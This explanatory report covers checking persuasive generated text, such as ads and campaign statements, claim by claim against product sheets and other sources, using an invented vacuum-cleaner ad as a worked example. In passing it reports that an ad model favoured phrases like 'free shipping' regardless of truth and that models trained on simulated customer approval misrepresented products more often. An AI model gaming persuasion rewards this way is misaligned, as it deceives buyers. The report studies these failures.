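# Checking persuasive generated text claim by claim against its source material

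## What it means to check persuasive text against its source

Companies, campaigns and charities use language models to write advertisements, candidate statements and appeals. The model usually works from a document, such as a product sheet or a biography, and it may add claims that the document does not contain. Claim-by-claim checking is a way to find those additions by splitting the text into single statements and comparing each one with the document. Researchers developed the method mainly on summaries and answers to questions. Persuasive text is a harder test of the method, because going beyond the document can make the text more persuasive.

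### Claims and verdicts

Persuasive text is text that someone writes, or has a model write, to make a reader buy, vote for, support or believe something. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines persuasion as any influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This definition includes both deception, which works by inducing false beliefs, and open argument from evidence.

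The source is the document or data that the writer worked from. A claim is a single statement that a checker can test on its own, also called an "atomic claim" or "atomic fact" in the literature. To be testable on its own, a claim must include the context needed to understand it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. Replacing "he" with "George Harrison" identifies the person, but the sentence must also indicate the date, as in "George Harrison was 25 when his album 'Wonderwall Music' came out".

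The verifier, meaning the model or program that compares a claim with the source, returns one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the source backs the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the source conflicts with the claim.
- **Not in the source:** the source is silent.

Rashkin and colleagues propose that a passage P supports a claim s if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The test allows inference. If a passage says that Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album was released in November 1968, a reader who does the subtraction will accept that he was 25 when it came out, even though the passage doesn't state his age.

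It is harder to tell whether a source contradicts a claim or just doesn't settle it. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators compare claims with Wikipedia. One example was "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the guidelines recommended "not enough information" unless the annotator found something more explicit, such as a refusal of Canadian citizenship. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was well above chance but far from perfect, at 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

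Some verifiers don't distinguish between claims the source contradicts and claims it omits. *MiniCheck* (2024), a small fact-checking model, sorts claims only into supported and unsupported, on the grounds that contradictions are rare in the data it was built for. In marketing, a wrong price and a real guarantee that the product sheet omits would get the same label, though a company would want to treat them very differently.

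### An invented example

Take the product sheet of a cordless vacuum cleaner. It lists:

- battery life of 40 minutes in eco mode and 12 minutes at full power;
- compatibility with a HEPA filter (a filter for very fine particles), sold separately;
- a noise level of 72 dB.

A model turns the sheet into this advertisement: "Up to 40 minutes at full power. HEPA-ready. Quieter than ever. Chosen by thousands. The clean your family deserves."

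Its lines pass or fail for different reasons.

### Faithful to the source, accurate about the world

A text is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. It is factually accurate if what it says about the world is true, which checkers usually judge from evidence on the web. A text can have either property without the other.

Suppose the vacuum's sheet lists a battery life of 40 minutes in eco mode, but the battery really lasts 25. An advertisement that repeats the 40-minute figure is faithful to the sheet but false. If the manufacturer gives a two-year guarantee that the sheet leaves out, an advertisement that mentions the guarantee is true, but the verdict on that claim is still "not in the source".

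A true statement can contradict its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for errors in summaries, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary stating that water is odourless would be correct but unfaithful. *HalluLens* (2025) points to the opposite case, in which a model faithfully repeats information that is out of date by the time someone reads it. Product sheets seem especially prone to this because they contain prices and specifications.

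The distinction goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. In one of their examples, a news article about the race for mayor of London didn't give the year of the election, but a model's summary and the journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they were true and improved the summary. Usage has varied since. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, so for them faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing.

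The difference between an unsupported claim and a false one matters in advertising. *FaithCAMERA* (Kato, Mita and colleagues, 2024) compares Japanese search advertisements with their landing pages, the pages a reader reaches by clicking. It gives the example of a page for glasses whose UV protection has improved by 20%. "Protect Your Eyes from the Sun's Harmful Rays" is true as common knowledge but is not stated on the page, while "30% More UV Protection" is wrong. Of 872 advertisements written by professionals, 673 (77.1%) contained something their landing page did not support. That count includes harmless commonplaces as well as errors, so it does not measure dishonesty. Still, a model trained to imitate human copy learns from text that routinely goes beyond its source.

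Kato and colleagues concede that an advertisement can be true without being faithful to its source. They still check for faithfulness because it is more practical. To confirm a true addition, the checker has to find outside evidence, and the right place to look differs by industry, whereas the landing page is already at hand. This is a good argument for starting with the source, but the result depends on the source's quality, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to a separate evaluation. The vacuum's manufacturer can use a check against the sheet to find out whether the model made something up, but a buyer would need other evidence of how long the battery lasts.

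One model can be better than another at keeping to a given document but worse at answering factual questions from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the two abilities separately in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on long answers that had to stay within a document and 57.1% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and 30.6% respectively. Newer models have replaced both, but this reversal is reason enough not to treat a general-knowledge score as evidence that a model will keep to a product sheet.

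### Why persuasive text is harder to check

A summary of a report ideally leaves out the less important details, but a copywriter leaves out what would put the buyer off. A claim-by-claim check misses these omissions because it checks only the statements in the text. Jones and Bergen use the selective use of facts to illustrate that there is no bright line between rational argument and manipulation. Text can also mislead without omitting anything. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built misleading stories by putting true statements in a different order.

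A checker also has to decide whether a sentence makes a claim at all. "A joy to use" contains nothing to look up. Advertising law calls such vague praise puffery and treats it as too general to be a factual claim. A comparison like "lighter than the rest" is hard to check for a different reason, because it names neither the rivals nor the weights. People who build datasets can avoid such sentences. Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.63% of their claims as too vague or ambiguous, and Cheng and colleagues steered the writers of their document tasks away from requests for creative responses. Someone checking an advertisement has to work with the text as written, and most of it may be vague.

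Cheng and colleagues found that an answer could also earn a high faithfulness score by saying very little. In one of their examples, the reply to a request for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy is only that wind is renewable and clean but has some challenges. Everything in the reply agrees with the document, so they added a separate step to disqualify answers that fail to address the request. Copying has a similar effect. Kato and colleagues assembled advertisements from sentences copied from landing pages. Annotators judged all 100 in a sample faithful, but the advertisements had little in common with the faithful ones that professionals had written for the same pages. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the text does its job.

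An advertisement is meant to affect the reader, and this is probably its deepest difference from a summary. Developers can train a model on that effect directly. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) describes a decade of work whose ultimate goal is better advertising performance, commonly measured by click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click). It also reports that the developers of a 2021 system found their model favored attractive phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" whether or not these were true of the seller. They added a term to the training reward to discourage such phrases, and without it the share of texts with unfaithful claims rose significantly.

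Meta later trained a model on clicks at a much larger scale. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, which rewrites an advertiser's own text into several variations. Training pushes the model towards a high value of

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here x is the input and y is the text the model generates. The term r is a score from a second model that learned from past advertisements which wordings attract more clicks. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, length(y) counts the word pieces in the text, and β and α set the weight of these two penalties. No term measures whether y contains facts missing from x, so accuracy counts in the formula only if accurate wording happens to attract clicks. There is some protection, because the drift penalty limits how far the model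 can go and the advertiser decides which variations to run. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% over a model that had only learned to imitate curated advertisements.

Baidu's system, described in *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is rewarded for predicted conversions, meaning clicks that lead to a sale or another result the advertiser wants. It is also penalised for factual errors and discouraged from making exaggerated or misleading claims. The paper reports a 9.19% rise in conversions over the previous system. But the designers softened what began as minimum standards of quality into terms of one overall reward, so in principle high predicted conversions can make up for points lost on correctness. An experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) gives reason to worry about such pressure. After models were trained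 on the approval of simulated customers, their sales pitches misrepresented the product more often.

### The procedure and its origins

A full check has five steps: select, split, match, judge and score. The checker selects the sentences that contain something testable. It splits them into claims (decomposition) and rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text (decontextualisation). It then matches each claim to the relevant part of the source, and the verifier judges the pair and returns one of the three verdicts. Finally, the checker combines the verdicts into a score, such as the share of claims that the source supports. Systems often merge steps. For example, the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model find every specific and verifiable proposition in a sentence and decontextualise it in the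 same pass.

Part of this procedure comes from research on fact-checking. A 2014 dataset had 106 claims from fact-checking websites, too few to train much on. Thorne and colleagues built one with 185,445. Their annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then gave each claim a verdict and marked the evidence. The team's first system for the task got 31.87% of claims right when it also had to find the evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021) extended the task from prose to tables, which many product sheets use.

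The idea of checking a generated text against its source document comes from research on summaries. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark every unsupported stretch in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and more than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained at least one. Those systems are long obsolete, but another finding has held up better. Automatic measures of entailment matched the annotators' judgements more closely than the usual measures based on overlapping words. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second, and most later verifiers use a model to test for some version of this relationship between source and claim.

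*MiniCheck* treats the two lines of work as one task because both compare a statement with a document. By then the texts being checked had grown longer. FActScore, a metric that splits generated biographies into atomic facts, yields 26 to 41 facts from a text of 110 to 150 words. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. More recent work has moved into specialised fields. *VetScore* (2026), for example, checks long answers to veterinary questions claim by claim and weights each claim by the harm it could do.

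Researchers began checking advertising and political text against its sources later than they did other kinds of text. The benchmark that accompanies *MiniCheck* combines ten datasets of news and dialogue summaries, answers to search queries and other questions, and sentences from Wikipedia. None consists of advertisements or campaign messages.

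## Choosing the statements to check and splitting them into claims

### Finding the checkable sentences

Advertisements and campaign leaflets mix statements of fact with greetings, praise and calls to act. A product sheet cannot support or contradict "Treat yourself", so the selection step should keep only statements that a verifier can test.

VeriScore, a 2024 metric for long answers, includes this restriction in its prompt. The model extracts only claims that someone could verify against outside evidence and leaves out opinions, advice, hypothetical statements and personal experiences. For each sentence, it returns either a list of claims or the label "No verifiable claim". In a single call, it selects what to check, splits it into claims and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense out of context.

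*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system with a separate selection stage. A model receives each sentence together with its neighbours and the question that the text answers. It can discard the sentence, keep it whole, or rewrite it to keep only the verifiable part. In "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", for example, whether the flag is iconic is a matter of taste, so a good selector drops the adjective and keeps the stars and stripes. Copywriters often write sentences like this ("our stunning new 1.2 kg laptop"). A selector that can only accept or reject whole sentences will either pass the praise to the verifier or leave the laptop's weight unchecked.

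Some systems select claims worth checking, for instance because they could do harm or because the public cares about them. Metropolitansky and Larson consider that standard too subjective and ask only whether a claim is verifiable. Three annotators, one of them an author, sorted 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers by whether they contained a factual claim. Even this took practice to judge consistently, and their agreement rose from 0.44 out of 1 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round. They found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences. Advertising copy probably has a lower share of such sentences and more borderline cases.

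Selectors sometimes skip sentences that contain claims and sometimes extract claims from sentences that contain none. VeriScore skipped 32.2% of the sentences that the annotators thought contained a claim, and Claimify skipped 6.1%. A third method, DnD, skipped almost none of them, but it has no instructions for sentences without facts, and it produced claims from 97% of the sentences that contained no claim.

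For persuasive text, skipping a claim that should be checked seems worse than checking a statement that didn't need it. An unsupported claim that the selector drops never reaches the verifier, so text full of borderline claims can pass the check. When the selector keeps too much, the verifier usually marks some praise as "not in the source", which a person can quickly dismiss.

### Puffery, opinions, promises and slogans

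Advertising law draws a similar line. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, expects advertisers to have evidence for an objective claim before they publish it, but it doesn't ask for proof of puffery. US courts recognise two kinds of puffery: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. The more specific and measurable a statement is, the more likely a court is to treat it as a factual claim. An advertiser would need evidence for "30% more suction than the leading brand" but not for "The best vacuum you'll ever own". European Union law similarly allows exaggeration that consumers don't take literally.

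Context can determine whether a phrase makes a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court found that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. But Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with its rival's, and the court held that alongside those comparisons the slogan became a statement of fact about the ingredients. (Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.) A selector that reads one sentence at a time would treat the slogan the same way with or without the comparisons.

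The legal test is useful for a first pass, but a checker has reason to keep more statements than a court would. A court decides whether an advertiser is liable, while a company checking generated copy wants to know what the model added. For example, "Loved by families everywhere" might well pass as puffery, but the company may still want to know that nothing in its product sheet concerns families.

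Opinions become checkable once the text attributes them to someone. "Reviewers call it a joy to use" is a factual claim about reviewers, which can be checked by looking for such reviews in the source. Checking is harder when a writer attaches their own interpretation to a reported fact. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence in which John emphasises the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship could be John's or the writer's. Campaign text uses the same construction to more effect, as in "She voted against the bill, showing her contempt for farmers", where only the vote is checkable because the contempt is the writer's interpretation.

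A campaign promise can't be checked against the world before the election, because nobody can yet verify what the candidate will do, but it can be checked against the source, which here is the candidate's platform. The claim should therefore read "The candidate promises to freeze rents" rather than "The candidate will freeze rents". In *CREDENCE*, a system for checking and repairing splits, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) instruct the model to keep reporting verbs and never to turn a reported intention into an event. They found that a FActScore-style prompt could lose this kind of wording. In one case it reduced a sentence about what people "said they thought" to a plain statement of what they believed.

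A commercial promise can be a firm commitment even when it sounds like a boast. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the maker of a supposed influenza remedy offered £100 to anyone who caught the disease after using it as directed. The company argued in court that the offer was a mere puff, but the judges disagreed, partly because the advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was sincere. A selector that drops everything that sounds like salesmanship would also drop such guarantees, which are among the most important statements to check.

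Slogans often lack a subject or a verb, which leaves unclear what type of statement they are. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which could be advice to the reader or a report of what a company has done. The line introducing the list would usually show which is meant, but it may be missing if the selector is given only a few neighbouring sentences. A campaign poster may have no such line.

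A comparison that leaves out what it compares the product with, like the vacuum's "Quieter than ever", still makes a claim, but an unclear one. The advertisement could be comparing the vacuum with the maker's previous model, with all its earlier models or with nothing in particular. A sensible selector keeps the line and notes that the point of comparison is missing, because the product sheet may contain a comparison that fits. If it doesn't, the verdict is "not in the source", whichever comparison was meant.

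### From sentences to atomic facts

Min and colleagues set the pattern for splitting in 2023 with FActScore. They split a generated biography into sentences, then prompt a model, with a few worked examples, to break each sentence into short statements that each contain one piece of information. A verifier checks each statement against Wikipedia, and the score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports.

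In the original human study, annotators corrected the model's splits and then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Biographies by the ChatGPT of the time scored 58%. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Whole sentences were therefore too large a unit to check, because a single verdict on a mixed sentence would be partly wrong.

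Researchers still haven't agreed on what counts as one fact. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that one could also extract "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that atomicity has no clear endpoint and leave it out of their tests.

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, examined how much people and language models disagree when splitting text into facts. They annotated 13 German administrative documents by hand, three of them independently by two people, and had seven language models split 800 documents under the same guidelines. Agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models, even after several rewrites of the guidelines. Three documents are too few to show how much people disagree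 in general, but the kinds of disagreement are still informative. Annotators differed on how finely to divide sentences with "and" or "if", and on whether to repeat a condition in every fact that depends on it. Models often merged separate facts or left conditions out. An omitted condition would matter a great deal in an advertisement, since "free delivery" and "free delivery on orders over £50" are different offers.

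Schmidt and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between keeping each fact short and making it understandable without the others. A short fact tends to depend on context it leaves out, and adding that context makes it longer.

### Disambiguation, decontextualisation and how to test them

Claimify handles ambiguity in a stage between selection and splitting. The model looks for words with an unclear reference, like "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. If, according to the context, Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, readers would probably agree on the second reading, and the model rewrites the sentence accordingly. If the context describes both companies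 only as "environmental pioneers", the model labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and Claimify extracts nothing from it, even if other parts of the sentence are clear.

This rule removed at most 5.4% of sentences from chatbot answers with any of the models tested. It could remove far more from advertisements, where ambiguity is often deliberate. It would make sense to send the removed sentences to a person, because it is useful to know when readers can't tell what a sentence means.

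In the last stage, the model splits what remains into claims and rewrites each one so that it can be understood on its own. It puts anything it inferred from context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that the checker can see which words the model added.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a set of claims by three tests:

- **Entailment:** if the text is true, every claim must be true.
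- **Coverage:** the claims should include the checkable pieces of information in each sentence and leave out the uncheckable ones. For the flag sentence, "The American flag is iconic" fails on both counts, because it keeps the opinion and loses the numbers.
- **Decontextualisation:** a claim should not have lost context that would change its verdict.

The third test checks whether a claim has enough context, which annotators find hard to judge consistently. A fact-checker could wrongly reject "John Smith supports government regulations", although it looks complete, if Smith said so in a podcast about electric vehicles and opposes regulation elsewhere. In a claim about the Florida recount and Bush's presidency, "The court" needs no further detail because it can only mean the US Supreme Court. For the test, a model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. The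 test then gathers evidence for both versions and compares the verdicts. Missing context counts as a fault mainly when the verdicts differ. The test also penalises a claim that gets the right verdict from irrelevant evidence, such as a claim about a political "architect" that finds support in an article about a man who designs buildings.

The table compares Claimify with VeriScore, DnD and SAFE, another splitter without a selection step. All four ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the results in the last column are based on evidence from Google.

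| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable pieces covered | Uncheckable pieces left out | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

Claimify's main advantage is its coverage, and most of that advantage comes from the selection stage. Without this stage, its combined coverage score fell from 83.7% to 54.4%. When the selector could only accept or reject whole sentences, the score was 74.7%, so rewriting mixed sentences also matters. Claimify leads by only about two points on the context test, and its difference from VeriScore was not statistically significant when Bing was the search engine.

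The same two researchers designed Claimify and its tests, and they tried both only on chatbot answers. They also acknowledge that Claimify can flag "next year" as unclear but may not detect when a sentence gives no date at all, which matters for prices and offers.

### How the size of a claim changes its verdict

The vacuum advertisement from the previous section shows how the way a text is split can change the verdict. The good split below keeps each condition with the fact it limits. The bad one divides the battery claim in two and discards two lines as slogans.

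| Line in the advertisement | Good split | Bad split |
|---|---|---|
| "Up to 40 minutes at full power" | The vacuum runs for up to 40 minutes at full power: **contradicted** | The vacuum runs for up to 40 minutes: **supported**. The vacuum has a full-power setting: **supported** |
| "HEPA-ready" | The vacuum is compatible with a HEPA filter: **supported** | The vacuum is compatible with a HEPA filter: **supported** |
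| "Quieter than ever" | The vacuum is quieter than [the maker's earlier models]: **not in the source** | Discarded |
| "Chosen by thousands" | Thousands of people have chosen the vacuum: **not in the source** | Discarded |
| "The clean your family deserves" | Set aside as puffery | Discarded |

The sheet supports one of the four claims from the good split and all three from the bad split. The bad split therefore lets the advertisement pass and hides its serious error. The sheet lists 40 minutes in eco mode and 12 at full power, so each half of the divided claim is true, but the combination is false.

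This fault is easy to miss because every claim in the bad split follows from the advertisement, so the split would get a perfect entailment score. The context test would catch it, since the sheet supports "runs for up to 40 minutes" but contradicts the claim with "at full power" restored. In Metropolitansky and Larson's experiments, the short version was supported but the full version was not for between 6.5% and 8.2% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine.

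Splitting too finely causes other problems. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* compares several splitters on the same tests, where FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text. Many overlapped, and some were trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Trivial claims are almost always true, so they can pad a text's score, and each one requires another call to the verifier.

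Claims that are too large have the opposite fault, because a checker can miss one false part among true ones. In a biology example from Tran and colleagues, a sentence states that a gene variant has two effects on nerve cells and thereby causes certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supports both effects but contradicts the last part. Their verifier accepted the whole sentence but rejected the last part when it was checked separately. A verifier could make the same mistake with a long advertising sentence that contains three correct specifications and one invented one.

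DyDecomp, a 2025 system, learns when to split a text further from changes in the verifier's confidence. When another team re-ran it, it stopped at an average of 1.7 claims per text. On long Copilot answers, it recognised 93.7% of the supported ones but only 8.0% of the unsupported ones, an average of 50.9%, which is about what random guessing would achieve. These results come from a competitor's tests, but they have a plausible explanation. Most of a long answer is usually true, so a verifier that receives it nearly whole tends to approve it.

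The size of the units also affects how accurate a text appears. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) graded the same Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies by claim and by sentence. They found 72% of claims correct but only 46% of sentences, since one false detail makes a whole sentence count as wrong. They also removed subjective claims before grading but kept every sentence, which accounts for part of the gap. Grading was more consistent with the smaller units, as two different models gave the same grade to 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences.

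The best size therefore depends on the text. Tran and colleagues compared a verifier's accuracy with and without splitting on five fact-checking datasets. With their own splitter, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.9% on dense scientific claims but stayed at about 90% on the simple claims of FEVER. FActScore's prompt also raised accuracy on the scientific claims, to 75.4%, but lowered it on FEVER to 80.9%. The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of how the verdicts on the parts combine: either the majority verdict decides, or a single contradicted part is enough to reject the whole claim. Under majority voting, the biology sentence would still have passed, because two of its three parts were supported.

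For persuasive text, a reasonable rule is to separate facts that could be true or false independently, but to keep each fact with any conditions, quantities, dates, comparisons or speaker's name that limit it. For example, "up to" should stay with its number, and "sold separately" with the filter it describes.

### Training splitters and repairing their output

A current model with a plain prompt splits simple factual text well. Bouchard and colleagues manually checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. One claim misstated the original text, another 13 (3.2%) were correct but didn't make sense alone, and the model missed three claims. But these encyclopaedic answers contained few of the slogans and half-stated comparisons that make advertisements hard to split. The study also did not test choosing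 which statements to check in anything like sales copy.

One line of research fits the splitter to the verifier that will read its claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains a model with 8 billion parameters to work through four steps. It finds the verifiable part of a sentence, rewrites it to stand alone, lists the relationships that must survive (such as cause, time, comparison and attribution), and only then splits. The small model first learns from splits that a much larger model made. Reinforcement learning then rewards it by

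R = r_format + r_verifier + r_checklist

The first term rewards output in the right format. The third is a quality score from another model, which checks for instance that each claim keeps its qualifiers and adds nothing. The middle term depends on whether the split leads the verifier to the right answer:

r_verifier = 1 − (p − ℓ)²

Here ℓ is 1 if the original sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't, and p is the geometric mean of the verifier's confidence in the separate claims, which one low value pulls down sharply. If the verifier is 90% sure of each claim, the term is 0.99 when the original sentence is supported and 0.19 when it isn't. The splitter would therefore lose reward for a split like the bad one in the vacuum advertisement example, where a false sentence becomes two claims that the verifier accepts.

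Across six test settings, the trained splitter scored 71.8% on a measure that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight. VeriScore's prompt scored 69.8%, DyDecomp 65.9% and FActScore's prompt 65.5%. The same small model scored 69.2% with the new prompt but no training, so training added 2.6 points. The trained splitter produced 8.1 claims per text, close to VeriScore's 8.3.

Those gains were modest and uneven. On the long Copilot answers, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported texts was 55.5%, not far above chance. A splitter can also adapt too closely to its verifier. When the researchers trained the model without the checklist or the larger model's examples, it made fewer, larger claims. It improved on biographies like those it had trained on, but did worse than the untrained version on questions about world knowledge. A company that changes its verifier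 will probably need to test its splitter again.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three measures that assess the quality of a split directly. Completeness is the probability that the claims together cover the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from that text. Semantic entropy rewards a split for containing many claims that don't overlap. A splitter that returns the text unchanged gets a perfect score on completeness and correctness but zero on semantic entropy, so the measures need to be used together.

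Correctness guards against a splitter that fixes the text's errors. Huang imagines a text with a false statement about a man named Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter replaces it with his correct date of birth, the verifier approves the claim and the text gets credit for a fact it got wrong. The same could happen with an advertisement if the splitter can see the product sheet and changes "full power" to "eco mode" to match it. Keeping the source away from the splitter is a simple precaution.

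A small splitter that Huang trained on these measures, with 780 million parameters, scored 99.0% on correctness and 93.7% on completeness. Qwen3-32B, a general model 40 times its size, scored 94.8% and 95.7%. But when seven verifiers used the small model's splits, all seven were less accurate than with no splitting, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. With splits by GPT-4, three verifiers improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Huang attributes the losses to the rule that a text counts as supported only if every one of its claims is, so one doubtful fragment can cause a sound sentence to be marked unsupported. High splitting scores evidently don't guarantee more accurate verdicts. The measures also may not carry over to advertising, since Huang built the training data from Wikipedia summaries.

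Another option is to repair the splitter's output without changing the splitter. CREDENCE runs three automatic checks on a finished split. It uses grammar to find claims that still contain two statements, looks for missing names, dates and numbers, and compares claims to find near-duplicates. It then fixes what it can with simple rules, and if problems remain, the model tries once more.

On sentences written in the style of social media, the rules cut the share of Qwen3-8B's claims that still needed splitting from 8.7% to 4.0%. But Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they built that test set by joining sentences with the same conjunctions that their rules split on. On sentences that Wikipedia editors had divided by hand, the share was 6.6% both with and without the rules.

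Asking the model to try again helped more with missing details. On news text, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 84.4% of the names, dates and numbers in its first splits and 99.8% after a second attempt. But in about 4% of cases on the social media set, retrying made the split worse because the model merged claims it had already separated. In one case, it had correctly separated a vaccine's trial size from its effect on symptoms, then merged the two while restoring other details.

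Neither kind of repair would reliably fix the vacuum's battery claim. CREDENCE counts a detail as preserved if it appears in any of the claims, and it checks only names, places, dates and quantities, so it would look for "40 minutes" but not "at full power". CREDENCE also prompts the model to split "A because B" into A and B, which removes the causal link. If an advertisement reads "You'll sleep better because our filter traps dust", the verifier would check one claim about sleep and one about dust, but not whether the filter has any effect on sleep.

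## Matching each claim to the source and reaching a verdict

### Preparing the source

For the vacuum advertisement, the source is a single product sheet. But a company often has several documents about one product, such as a manual, a retailer's listing and last year's sheet, and they don't always agree. In a political campaign, a candidate's biography, voting record and old press releases can conflict too. Someone has to decide which documents count and which one takes priority when they disagree. It is better to decide before seeing any verdicts, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever document supports the line the copywriter likes.

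*TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explicitly ranks its sources. DoorDash, a delivery company, uses it to fill gaps in its product catalogue, such as a missing size or dietary label. One model proposes values and quotes evidence for them, and an auditor model checks each value before it enters the catalogue. The seller's own catalogue data rank highest, followed by records from commercial data suppliers, product images and finally the web. When two sources conflict, the system uses the higher-ranked one, and it can use the web to fill gaps in the catalogue but not to correct existing entries. Images rank below text because models make more mistakes when they read facts from pictures. Among web pages, official product pages and manuals rank above retailers, and the model is told to avoid blogs, forums and reviews.

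A fixed ranking that puts the catalogue above the manual keeps the catalogue's errors even when the manual is right. For persuasive text, the ranking should probably depend on the type of claim, so that the price list ranks first for prices and the voting record ranks above the biography for how a candidate voted. The people who maintain those facts are better placed to set the ranking than the copywriters.

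The checker also needs the version of the source that the text was generated from. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online shop's system that writes advertisements from real-time product data because the catalogue keeps changing. To check such an advertisement for faithfulness, the company has to keep a dated copy of the data used to write it. Otherwise a price that was right on Monday can look invented on Friday. Comparing the advertisement with Friday's data is still useful, but it shows whether the text is out of date, not whether the model made something up.

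Finally, the document has to be about the same product. TRACE uses an image or web page only if the brand, variant, size and pack count all match, and it discards pages about similar variants however relevant they look. For example, a vacuum might come in a standard and a "Pro" version with different batteries. If the checker used the Pro spec sheet to check text about the standard model, it could confidently approve a battery life that the standard model doesn't have.

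### Prose passages and specification tables

Prose is hard to check mainly because the support for a claim may be worded differently from the claim or spread over several sentences. Tables have more predictable wording, but their numbers mean little without the row, column heading and unit. The vacuum's "40", for example, is its battery life in minutes, and only in eco mode. A claim therefore matches only if the number, quantity, unit, product variant and test condition all agree.

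Some differences between a claim and its source are harmless, and a checker can remove them before the comparison. TRACE treats "NiMH" and "nickel-metal hydride" as the same value, and also "60 Hz" and "60Hz". Its auditor also accepts small rounding differences, "within 2% or 0.5 absolute". Using one tolerance for every quantity is risky, though. If meeting either limit is enough, a 1.2 kg laptop could pass as 0.8 kg. Setting a separate tolerance for each kind of quantity, such as weight, price or noise level, would be safer.

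*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) makes this kind of distinction when checking generated descriptions of homes for sale. Details such as the number of bathrooms must be exactly right, while the address only has to be roughly right and gets a graded score. But the check starts from the attributes in the listing and looks at how the description presents them. As written, the formula would not count a sea view that the model invented, because no listed attribute corresponds to it. Starting from the claims in the text avoids this gap.

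Ranges need care because copywriters tend to choose the better end. A sheet that gives a charging time of 3 to 4 hours supports "charges in as little as 3 hours" but not "charges in 3 hours".

Ordinary-sounding words can also have a technical meaning. *Auto prompting without training labels* (Satyadharma, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2025) describes checks on Amazon's catalogue that compare a product's listed attributes with its description. In one example, a jacket is listed as water-resistant, but its description says it "keeps you dry in heavy downpours". These conflict because water-resistant fabric protects only against light rain, whereas waterproof fabric keeps water out. A verifier that compares general meaning could easily miss the conflict because the two claims sound compatible.

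### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two pieces of text and estimates how likely it is that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To verify a claim, the checker gives the model the source as the first text and the claim as the second.

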